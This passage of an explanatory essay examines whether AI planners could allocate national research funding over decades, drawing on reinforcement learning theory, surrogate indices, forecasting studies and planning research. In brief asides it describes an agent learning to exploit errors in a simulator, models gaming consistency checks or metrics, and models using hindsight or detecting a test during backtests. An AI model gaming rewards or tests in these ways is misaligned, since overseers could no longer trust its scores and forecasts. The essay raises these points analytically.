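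The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, puts a limit on this kind of error. Suppose that at every step the model misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability of what happens next, and that no single reward is larger than R. For any fixed policy, the gap between its value in the model and its value in the real world is then at most

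γεR ÷ (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because the model can make an error at any step within the effective horizon, and the other because a single error can affect all later rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore describes the error as growing with the square of the effective horizon. The table assumes ε is one in a thousand per month and R is 1.

| γ (monthly) | Effective horizon | Worst-case error in value | Share of the largest possible value |
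|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 months | 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 100 months | 9.9 | 10% |
| 0.998 | 500 months | 250 | 50% |

A model of a national research system with an error of only one part in a thousand per month could still be wrong by half of everything at stake over the longest horizon. Any real model would probably be less accurate than that.

The table somewhat overstates the danger, because once the model has taken a wrong turn, a second wrong turn can't lose the same rewards again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) accounts for this and gives a tighter limit, which rises less than proportionally with ε. It lowers the table's last figure from 50 per cent to about 33. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), Lobel and Parr's work shows that the limit's dependence on the horizon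 is built into the problem, so any further improvement has to come from training the model differently.

These are worst cases, and random errors often partly cancel, though a systematic error like the one about physicists does not. Engineers take these errors into account. According to the survey, some agents plan fewer than ten steps ahead in a learned model before going back to real data.

### Looking less far ahead

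If long plans magnify a model's errors, a planner may do better with a shorter plan. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations and two possible actions. They judged every policy with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 but let the planner use a lower one, which effectively shortened its plans. The planner estimated its model from 5 to 50 records of ten steps each.

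The best discount factor γ for the planner was far below 0.99. It rose as the planner received more data, but even with the most data, its average over all the problems stayed under 0.65. That gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in a small sample for real patterns. A planner that looks only one step ahead has few policies to choose between, because immediate rewards largely determine which is best. For a planner that looks far ahead, almost any policy is best under some model of the world. With little data, it is likely to pick a policy that looks good because of errors in its model. The researchers' formula for the possible loss has two parts. The loss from ignoring later rewards shrinks as γ rises, while the loss from trusting a poor model grows as γ rises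 and shrinks with more data. The best horizon is therefore usually between the shortest and the longest.

In these random problems, each action leads to one of five situations with fairly mixed probabilities, so the effects of a choice fade quickly and looking far ahead helps little. Basic research produces almost all its benefits late, and a planner with a three-year horizon would never fund any, so a funder shouldn't ignore everything after year three. The experiment also judged every plan with the same discount factor, 0.99, however far ahead the planner looked. Similarly, a government can care fully about results in 2056 and still distrust a detailed plan that runs until then.

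One practical approach is to plan further ahead where the model is more accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimates how much error the model accumulates around each situation and sets the planning horizon accordingly. For example, a funder can predict fairly well how many experienced physicists there will be in ten years, since most of them are already in training or at work, but it can predict much less about which computing methods they will use. Treating several years of work as a single step, or macro-action, would also shorten the chain of predictions, provided that the planner can predict the result of each step.

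### How developers train agents for long tasks

Language model agents have become much better at long tasks. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one method for training them in detail. The agent's main task is to reproduce a published machine learning paper by reading it, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours.

Liu and colleagues first trained their model to imitate a stronger one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They collected thousands of long records of Claude doing such tasks and cut them into overlapping pieces that their own model could read. They then used reinforcement learning. They found 12-hour attempts impractical for this, so they stopped the agent after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. Its average score on the reproduction test rose from 55.9 after imitation to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after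 the three stages. Each stage also added training, so longer attempts may account for only part of the gain.

Another language model graded the agent's code against a detailed list of criteria, and the grade served as the reward. For training, an AI system wrote these lists using each paper and its original code. The agent made several attempts at each task, and training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in the attempts that scored above average.

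Little of this applies to research funding. Thirty years is more than 40,000 times as long as a six-hour attempt. The marking also measures how well the agent reproduces a paper whose results are already known, not how well it judges in advance whether research is worth funding. And a funder can't make several attempts from the same starting point. Britain, for example, can't run its 2026 research budget five times and compare the results.

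Not every company necessarily uses this published method, but the same difficulty appears throughout the research. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for language model agents. They found that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by rewarding steps along the way. Paying people to judge those steps is expensive. One well-known project on mathematics problems needed 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, so many developers use automatic judges instead. Chen and colleagues warn that if training and later tests use the same definition of progress, both can be wrong together.

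Nobody can check whether this year's grant to a physics laboratory was a good step towards a result in 2056, in the way that a mathematician can check whether a step in a proof is valid.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI has relied too heavily on human data. They say that a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know, and that useful human text is running out. They want agents that learn from their own actions over months or years, in what they call streams of experience. As evidence, they cite AlphaProof, a program that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

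Silver and Sutton also want to change where rewards come from. When an expert scores an agent's proposal before anyone tries it, the agent can't learn to make proposals that are better than the expert realises. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure what happened in the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. In research funding, peer reviewers score proposals before the work begins, so an agent trained on their scores would learn to predict the reviewers, including their mistakes. An agent trained on what the research eventually achieved might outperform the reviewers.

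But those achievements take decades to appear. A proof checker can mark millions of proofs because each takes a computer little time. An agent that began dividing the research budget today with a 30-year goal would get its first complete result in 2056, however fast its computers were. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs real-world trials that "cannot be completed overnight", and suggest that such delays may slow AI's improvement of itself. They also say that agents will need better ways of estimating value from streams that haven't finished yet. A research funder needs such methods, but Silver and Sutton offer them as a direction for research, not as something that already works.

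Running many agents at once helps with some questions. A hundred funders in different countries could reach 680 projects per group much sooner by sharing their results. They would still wait 30 years for the last result, and they would learn less about national strategy, because each country has only one economy and the countries affect each other.

### Can simulators or history fill the gap?

Simulators have worked very well for training agents to play games, where the programmer knows the rules exactly. Supporters of AI planning can argue that an agent can practise in a simulator instead of waiting decades for results. But even Silver and Sutton say that agents trained this way did not progress to open-ended real-world problems, where the rewards are many and poorly defined.

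A more hopeful example comes from robotics, where a policy learned in a simulator sometimes fails on a real robot. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) shows that the robot can still use the simulator to learn how to explore, meaning which actions to try in order to learn quickly. For one class of problems, this approach needs exponentially less real experience than copying the simulated policy directly or learning without a simulator. A funder could similarly use a simulator to design small trials of new funding rules. That would help with questions that can be answered quickly, such as whether a shorter application form attracts more young researchers, but for slow questions someone would still have to run the trial and wait for the results.

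An engineer can also correct a robot's simulator easily, because comparing it with the robot takes minutes. A simulator of British research would be a world model built from a few decades of records, and the simulation lemma applies to it. Running it for a million simulated years would show what its assumptions imply but add no new facts about how research leads to benefits. If its builders had the physicists' departure rate wrong, the agent would learn to exploit the error.

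Historical text is a better source, because it describes many projects that have already ended. Language models are trained on a large amount of it and can recall cases that no official has heard of. Silver and Sutton object that a system trained on human thought adopts its errors. They suggest that an AI trained on the writings of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. Researchers escaped such ideas by running experiments, which reading alone can't replace.

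The historical record also has gaps. People write up successes more often than failures, and nobody can write up what a rejected project would have achieved. Past decisions are also hard to use as tests of a model. If officials ask a current model whether the aneurysm study should have been funded in 1984, its training data probably includes the fact that Britain now screens for aneurysms, so a good answer proves little. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1984, which would have far less to learn from.

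Researchers can sometimes use old records instead of waiting 30 years for results, if something close to chance decided which projects got funded. For example, economists used the NIH's peer-review rules to estimate the effect of funding on patents. An AI agent could search archives for more cases like this, and that may be the best use it can make of history.

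## Can early signals replace the final results?

A funder that can't wait thirty years has to judge its programmes by something it can measure sooner. Medical researchers do this routinely. A cancer trial may report whether tumours shrank, because finding out whether patients lived longer would take several more years. An early measurement that stands in for a final result is called a surrogate, and a research funder's usual surrogates are citations, patents and reviewers' scores. A funder can also ask people or AI systems to forecast the final result.

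### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the final outcome. The method needs an older dataset that records both early and final outcomes. It also needs data from a new experiment, showing who took part in a programme and their early outcomes, but not yet their final outcomes.

The researchers first use the old data to fit an equation that predicts the final outcome from the early ones. They then apply the equation to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for people in the programme with the average for people outside it. In the simplest version, the programme's estimated long-term effect is

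Σⱼ bⱼdⱼ

where dⱼ is the programme's effect on early outcome j, and bⱼ is the weight that the old data give to that outcome. Suppose old records link each extra patent to £2 million of later benefit, and each extra trained researcher to £1 million. A programme that produces three more patents and four more researchers than its comparison group gets an estimate of £10 million.

The estimate is right only under three assumptions:

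- **Unconfoundedness:** once the researchers allow for recorded differences, only the programme separates the two groups in the experiment. Assigning people at random ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the programme affects the final outcome only through the early outcomes in the equation.
- **Comparability:** early outcomes predict the final one equally well in the old data and the new.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training scheme of the 1980s. The organisers had assigned welfare recipients at random, and other researchers had followed the participants for nine years. Athey and colleagues treated about 5,400 people in Riverside as the new experiment and hid their later results. They used 13,725 people in three other places as the old data. The Riverside scheme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The surrogate index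 estimated 6.1 points from the first six quarters alone. Assuming that the early effect would continue gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded.

That result is impressive, but the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years to compare with. With one quarter of data, the estimated effect was only 1.1 points. The comparability assumption also failed a statistical test at six quarters, even though the estimate was close to the nine-year result. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. When they dropped comparability instead, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so the data no longer showed whether the scheme had helped.

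*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a commercial test in which the index, using only one month of data, matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue. Both tests cover much shorter periods than a research funder cares about.

Comparability is the assumption that most clearly fails for research funding. Data on thirty-year results have to come from projects that began before about 1996, and research has changed since then. If reference lists have doubled in length, for example, an average paper now collects twice as many citations for the same quality of work, and an equation fitted to the old data would predict twice the benefit. A World Bank blog post raises the same worry about using Mexican records to predict the long-term effects of job training in Guatemala. A funder can't check comparability without the final results of the new programmes.

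Surrogacy is also doubtful, especially for basic research. The aneurysm study had reported nothing after five years, so an index would have had few early results to use. Unconfoundedness is the easiest of the three to satisfy, since a funder can choose by lottery among applications of similar quality. But the old data can still make the index misleading. If excellent laboratories produce both more citations and more eventual benefit, the link between the two may be due to the quality of the laboratories. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) shows that the standard method can fail when there are unrecorded factors like this, and proposes a version designed to account for them.

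Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results. Evaluators of job-training schemes can fill such a library within a decade or so, but research funders would need several decades to add their first entries.

### Citations, patents and reviewers' scores

Reviewers' scores contain some information. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, followed more than 130,000 NIH grants. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer later patents. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants with the best scores and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group. Panels seem able to tell strong applications from weak ones but have much more trouble ranking the strong ones, where most of the hard funding decisions lie. Both studies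 compared the scores with citations or publications, which are themselves early signals.

Some good research gathers citations too late to help a funder. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, measured a paper's novelty by whether it drew on journals that nobody had combined before. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited after 15 years, but not after three. A funder that looked only at three-year counts would tend to cut work that later proved influential.

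Patents are a better measure of commercial value than of benefit to society. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) found that firms whose patents averaged one more citation each had a stock-market value about 3 per cent higher. A simple count of patents doesn't measure this difference in quality, and no count of patents would have reflected the value of a trial showing that screening saves lives.

All three signals get worse once money depends on them. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. For example, suppose a project's score is its true value plus a second part unrelated to value, such as good presentation, and that the two parts vary equally and independently. A project that scores 10 points above average is, on average, 5 points better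 in true value. If some applicants now work much harder on presentation than others, the variance of the second part might triple. The same 10-point lead would then indicate an average lead of only 2.5 points in true value.

Something similar has happened to citations and patents. Italy began using citation measures in academic promotions after a 2010 reform. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation Gaming Induced by Bibliometric Evaluation*, found that the share of citations to Italian papers that came from within Italy then rose faster than the equivalent share in comparable countries. Dang and Motohashi (2015) estimated that Chinese patent subsidies had raised patent counts by more than 30 per cent, which made the counts a worse guide to innovation. Reviewers' scores can be distorted too, because language models have made it easier to write a polished application. An AI planner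 that divides money by any of these measures would give researchers more reason to inflate it, and would then learn from the distorted figures.

### Forecasts over decades

A forecast doesn't need a fixed formula, so a good forecaster can take account of changes that would spoil an index. But it is hard to find out who is good at forecasting decades ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), written for a large grant-maker, examined past forecasts covering ten years or more and concluded that we can learn little from them. Many were too vague to check, and few came with probabilities. Most could not be compared with a simple baseline, such as predicting no change, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy.

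The best evidence comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which used forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could check all of these forecasts against what had happened.

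They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a formula that gave every country the average rate of change on the list, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
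|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: average-rate formula | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average-rate formula | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists forecast well even 25 years ahead, giving an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't. Specialist knowledge brought no advantage in forecasting border changes, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

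This is better than a sceptic would expect, but the evidence is thin. Only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' success depends heavily on those three cases. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They suggest that nuclear weapons were easier to forecast because the engineering behind them is well understood. On that reasoning, a funder could put some trust in a specialist's 25-year forecast for a fusion power plant, where the remaining steps are largely known, but should put much less in a forecast of which field will produce the next great surprise.

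### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now forecast events a few months away about as well as the best people. As recently as February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still rated its professional forecasters above AI and projected that AI would catch up by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench continually tests forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

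Whether AI has matched human forecasters is still disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new human round this autumn. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are a harder standard to meet. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, looked at ForecastBench questions on which forecasters were given the market price, and found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten it. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of general-purpose models with a search tool, the best model had a Brier score of 0.208, against 0.176 for the market (lower is better). The leading forecasting companies add extra data and combine models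 from several developers, which may explain why their systems do better in competitions.

A funder can't tell from this how accurate the same systems are over decades. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions answered so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by reading the news closely and assuming that most things stay as they are, but neither helps much with forecasting 2056. Even exceptional human skill has been measured over short periods. A 2015 study cited in the Hindustan Times article found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Developers also improve their systems by rerunning them on questions that have since been answered. There are thousands of such questions about the past year, but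 very few good ones about 25-year periods.

A funder also needs answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if it doubled the physics budget, compared with leaving it alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Newer systems may have improved, and the institute is preparing another test. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a funder, because governments tend to double research budgets when the economy is strong, so growth after such an increase may owe little to the research.

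### Predicting the results of research

In *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results*, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real version 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 per cent. However, both could see the methods of a study that somebody had already judged worth doing, while a funder has to choose before the methods are available or anyone has made that judgement.

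*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem closer to a funder's: predicting which of two ideas for improving AI would perform better in experiments. A model trained for the task and given a tool for searching papers was right 77 per cent of the time, while leading models without that training did no better than chance. On a subset about language processing, the trained model scored 64 per cent and human experts scored 49 per cent. Its accuracy on unpublished ideas was also about 64 per cent. That accuracy is useful for choosing next month's experiments, but the training depended on thousands of pairs of ideas with known results, and AI experiments produce results within days or weeks.

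AI can also forecast which topics will grow. Gu and Krenn's *Forecasting High-Impact Research Topics via Machine Learning on Evolving Knowledge Graphs* (2025) used a network of scientific concepts from 21 million papers to predict which new combinations of concepts would attract many citations over the next few years. In most of the experiments, the model ranked a combination that later became highly cited above one that didn't more than 90 per cent of the time. These forecasts predict attention, so they share all the weaknesses of short-term citation counts. If a funder moved money into the predicted topics, the extra papers would also help make the prediction come true.

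AI systems already make forecasts about final benefits that nobody can yet check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer asked a FutureSearch system whether a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. After five minutes and a web search, it put the chance at 7 per cent, citing the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, fifty years of failed vaccine research and the likelihood that few people would keep using a preventive spray. These reasons are sensible and a funder could check each one, but the forecast can't be scored until 2040, and even then a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 7 per cent was right. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that FutureSearch's co-founder nevertheless expects some customers to use such forecasts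 to decide which medical treatments to fund.

### Checking whether forecasts are consistent

Although nobody can mark a forecast for 2056 today, a funder can check whether an agent's forecasts fit together. If the agent gives a vaccine a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, at least one figure must be wrong, because anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Similarly, the probabilities that a trial will succeed and that it will fail must add up to 100 per cent. If an event has a constant chance f in each period, its chance over T periods is

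1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so a 10 per cent chance per decade becomes 27 per cent over three decades. An agent that still says 10 per cent for the whole period needs to explain why the chance falls.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025) automated tests like these. It generated sets of logically related questions and measured the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's contradictory answers. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Among the people Tetlock and colleagues studied, the most accurate forecasters also came closer to the compounding formula when they extended a five-year forecast to 25 years.

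Consistency checks take little effort and would catch careless mistakes in a research plan, but they don't show whether a consistent set of forecasts is true. An agent that gave every breakthrough a 1 per cent chance per decade and compounded it correctly would pass, and so would one that used 20 per cent, although the two would recommend very different budgets. The evidence linking consistency to accuracy in language models also comes from short-range questions. If developers began training models to pass the checks, Goodhart's law would apply too, and the models could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

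### Testing a planner on past decades

Backtesting could avoid the wait for final results, but a language model's training data already covers what happened, so the model may use that knowledge in the test. In a backtest, a funder would give an AI planner the information available in 1984, ask it to divide that year's research budget and compare its choices with what happened over the next forty years, much as investors test trading strategies on old prices.

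Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this, because models can't reliably identify which parts of their knowledge date from after a given day, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). The paper's method breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims and keeps only those it can verify as belonging to the right period. That removes open references to later events, but a general impression that a field is promising would be harder to remove.

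*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows how much a partial memory of the outcome can distort a backtest. In its model, a leak moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest answer to the true one, which removes a share w(2 − w) of the Brier score. Suppose an honest forecaster in 1984 would have given a breakthrough a 20 per cent chance, and it happened. The honest Brier score is 0.64. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 60 per cent and lowers the score to 0.16, removing three quarters of the error.

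In the same model, the distortion is largest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and that later writers covered heavily. In research, these are the famous breakthroughs, which account for much of the total benefit. A backtest is therefore least reliable on the cases that matter most to a funder.

The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie found that this check flagged four of five leading models even on questions whose answers they could not have memorised, because training data legitimately contain more information relevant to events close to that date. They propose two better checks. One looks for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly where the training data end, which is little help for events that finished decades earlier. The other compares the model with a similar one that was not trained on the answers,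 but a model trained only on text from before 1984 would probably be too weak for this comparison.

Search tools let in more hindsight. *ForecastGym* compared search results saved at the time of a forecast with results from searches made after the answer was known. The forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.224 with the saved results. With later searches that supposedly returned only pages from before the forecast, it was 0.137 using one search engine and 0.080 using another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Web pages change without their dates changing, and search engines rank old pages using what has since become important. In the paper's example, a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous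 only after the pandemic began.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a model can detect that it is being tested in 2025, it can infer that the answer is no, because the testers already know the answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, test cases from histories of science would mostly be successes, so a planner could score well by approving everything.

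A funder's archives might support a fairer test. According to Zhang and Stadie, leaks matter little for obscure questions, and most old grant applications are obscure. The funder could remove names and dates from a random sample of unpublished files, including failed projects, and give the planner no search tool. This could show whether the planner can tell ordinary successes from ordinary failures. But the sample would contain few or no breakthroughs, so the test couldn't show whether the planner would have recognised one.

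## What abstract reasoning does such a plan need?

A funder that decided every week whether to continue its current programme would make 1,560 yes-or-no choices in thirty years. Those choices could form 2¹⁵⁶⁰ different sequences, a number with 470 digits, and no computer could compare them all. If the funder instead picked one of four programmes every five years, it would make six decisions, and a laptop could quickly compare all 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences.

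A planner can also avoid comparing whole sequences by working backwards, a method that computer scientists call dynamic programming. The planner finds the best choice at the last review for every situation the funder might face by then, uses the values of those choices to find the best choices at the review before, and so on back to the first. Suppose that either good or bad news arrives between reviews, and that the funder's situation depends only on the news so far. The funder could then face 63 situations over the six reviews. With four choices in each, there are 4⁶³ possible plans, but working backwards takes only 252 calculations (63 × 4).

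When a planner makes decisions weekly, working backwards helps only if many different histories lead to the same situation. A planner looking decades ahead therefore needs to use longer steps and distinguish between fewer situations.

### Longer steps

Reinforcement learning researchers shorten plans with macro-actions, which treat a long run of actions as one step. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives each macro-action a start condition, an internal policy and a stopping condition. For a screening trial, the start condition might be that a workable test and a willing team exist. The internal policy would cover the week-to-week work, such as recruiting patients and replacing staff. The stopping condition would end the trial when it had followed enough patients, or earlier if it was harming them.

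The planner then values a macro-action o in situation s as

Q(s, o) = E[R + γᵏV(s′)]

where R is the discounted benefit that arrives during the programme, k is the number of steps it lasts, s′ is the situation it leaves behind, and V is the value of the best plan from there. With yearly steps and a 3 per cent discount rate, whatever follows a five-year programme keeps 86 per cent of its value.

Longer steps also give errors fewer chances to build up. If a planner made 1,560 weekly predictions, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, it would have a 21 per cent chance of getting them all right. It would have the same chance with six five-year predictions, which cover the same 30 years, if each had an independent 77 per cent chance of being right.

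A small robotics experiment shows the practical benefit. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls. When Robocurve let it send several commands at once and adjust the arms' speed, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. The speed setting may account for part of the gain.

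Fixed steps can rule out good plans, however, because the best moment to switch may come halfway through a programme. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that an agent that drops a macro-action whenever switching has a higher value does at least as well as one that always finishes. The proof assumes the agent knows those values, so a funder that only guesses them could stop a slow but sound project too early.

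### Fewer situations

A full description of British research would include every laboratory, contract and member of staff. State abstraction instead groups together situations that call for the same choice. If a funder rated a field as low, medium or high on skilled people, equipment and evidence of promise, it would have 27 situations to consider. Planning six reviews with four options each would then take at most 648 calculations.

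Grouping has a cost when the situations in a group differ. Suppose that the long-run value of any given programme varies by at most ε within a group. A funder that makes the best choice for one situation in the group loses at most 2ε by making the same choice in another. It may have overrated the chosen programme by ε and underrated the best alternative by ε. Over the whole plan, the loss is at most

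2ε ÷ (1 − γ)

With five-year steps and a 3 per cent discount rate, γ is about 0.86, so an ε of £1 million limits the loss to about £15 million.

That limit applies only if the funder knows the true long-run values. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) proved a weaker limit for a planner that has to calculate the values from the grouped description. Their limit is 2ε/(1−γ)², or about £106 million in this example.

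The worst groupings combine situations that only look alike. Two trials may both have reported nothing after five years, one because its patients need longer follow-up and the other because it can't recruit patients. If continuing is worth £100 million for one and nothing for the other, the guarantee is useless. Recording whether each trial has finished recruiting would separate them.

### Causes at the right level of detail

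A planner also needs a model that is coarse enough to use but still predicts correctly what happens when the funder changes something. Researchers call this causal abstraction. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) set out a test for it in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Making a change in the detailed model and then summarising the result should give the same answer as making the matching change in the coarse model.

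Total spending on physics could easily fail this test. Suppose £10 million spent on doctoral students eventually produces £40 million of benefit, while the same sum spent on equipment produces £10 million. If 80 per cent of every past increase went to students and the rest to equipment, the records would show £34 million of benefit for every extra £10 million. A model based on total spending would fit those records perfectly. If a minister then spent the next £10 million entirely on equipment, the model would overstate the benefit by £24 million.

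More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the mix of spending on students and equipment never changed. The planner has to separate these two kinds of physics spending, but it can leave out details that don't alter the effect, such as which supplier sold the equipment. Deciding which details matter takes either knowledge of how research works or experiments that vary the mix. An AI system could suggest likely splits from its reading, and specialists could check them.

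### Situations without precedent

When a decision has no close match in the records, a planner can use a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one in some important way, and start from their success rate.

Choosing the class is the difficult part. Suppose that the basic programme with the £4,000 million prize involves building a new kind of physics machine. In invented records, 12 of 30 large physics machines met their scientific goals, but only 3 of 40 government energy technologies came into wide use. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the programme is worth £659 million today if its chance of success is 40 per cent, as for the physics machines, but £124 million if it is 7.5 per cent, as for the energy technologies. The rival applied programme is worth £138 million, so the choice of class determines which programme is worth more. An agent should show the results for several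 classes and explain why it prefers one.

Analogy compares how things work instead of counting outcomes. For example, specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons well, which is a reason to trust forecasts of whether a fusion power plant will work. The analogy is little help in forecasting whether anyone will buy one, because a power plant has to sell electricity at a competitive price, which a weapon never had to do.

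### Can language models plan?

Language models can produce many analogies and describe a plan at any level of detail. Researchers disagree about whether these models can work out a plan's consequences.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that a model reasoning step by step tends to follow what they call a greedy policy, picking whichever next action looks best at the time. For example, a funder might score programmes by the papers they will produce within five years, giving programme A 8 points and programme B 5 points. If A leads nowhere and B would train the specialists needed for a later breakthrough, a greedy funder still picks A and misses the breakthrough.

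Wang and colleagues proved that whenever step-by-step scores rank one action above another, there is some environment in which the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-scoring action, gets no reward while the best policy gets an arbitrarily large one. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans at each step, has the same weakness because it can discard the best plan at the first step. In some environments where every greedy policy gets no reward, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan.

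They tested this on questions that a model answers by following links through a network of facts. Each network contained a path to the answer, and they added traps, links that scored well at first but led the wrong way. Their method, FLARE, simulates possible paths three steps ahead, has a language model compare them and uses the results to choose one move. It then plans again from the new position. The accuracy column covers one of the three sets of questions.

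| Method | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Planning ahead clearly helped. In one set-up, a small model using FLARE scored 73.9 per cent, while the much larger GPT-4o, choosing one step at a time, scored 68.6 per cent. But these tests used models from 2024, and the proof covers less than the title suggests. A greedy policy works well if its scores already measure long-run value, as Q does in the formula for macro-actions, and a model can learn such scores through training. On a separate test of household tasks, a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as FLARE's 77.8 per cent.

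A funder would struggle to use either remedy, because FLARE requires a way to simulate and judge possible futures, and training requires the results of many past decisions. FLARE's method of committing to one move and then replanning is easier to copy, since a funder that pays in stages already does much the same.

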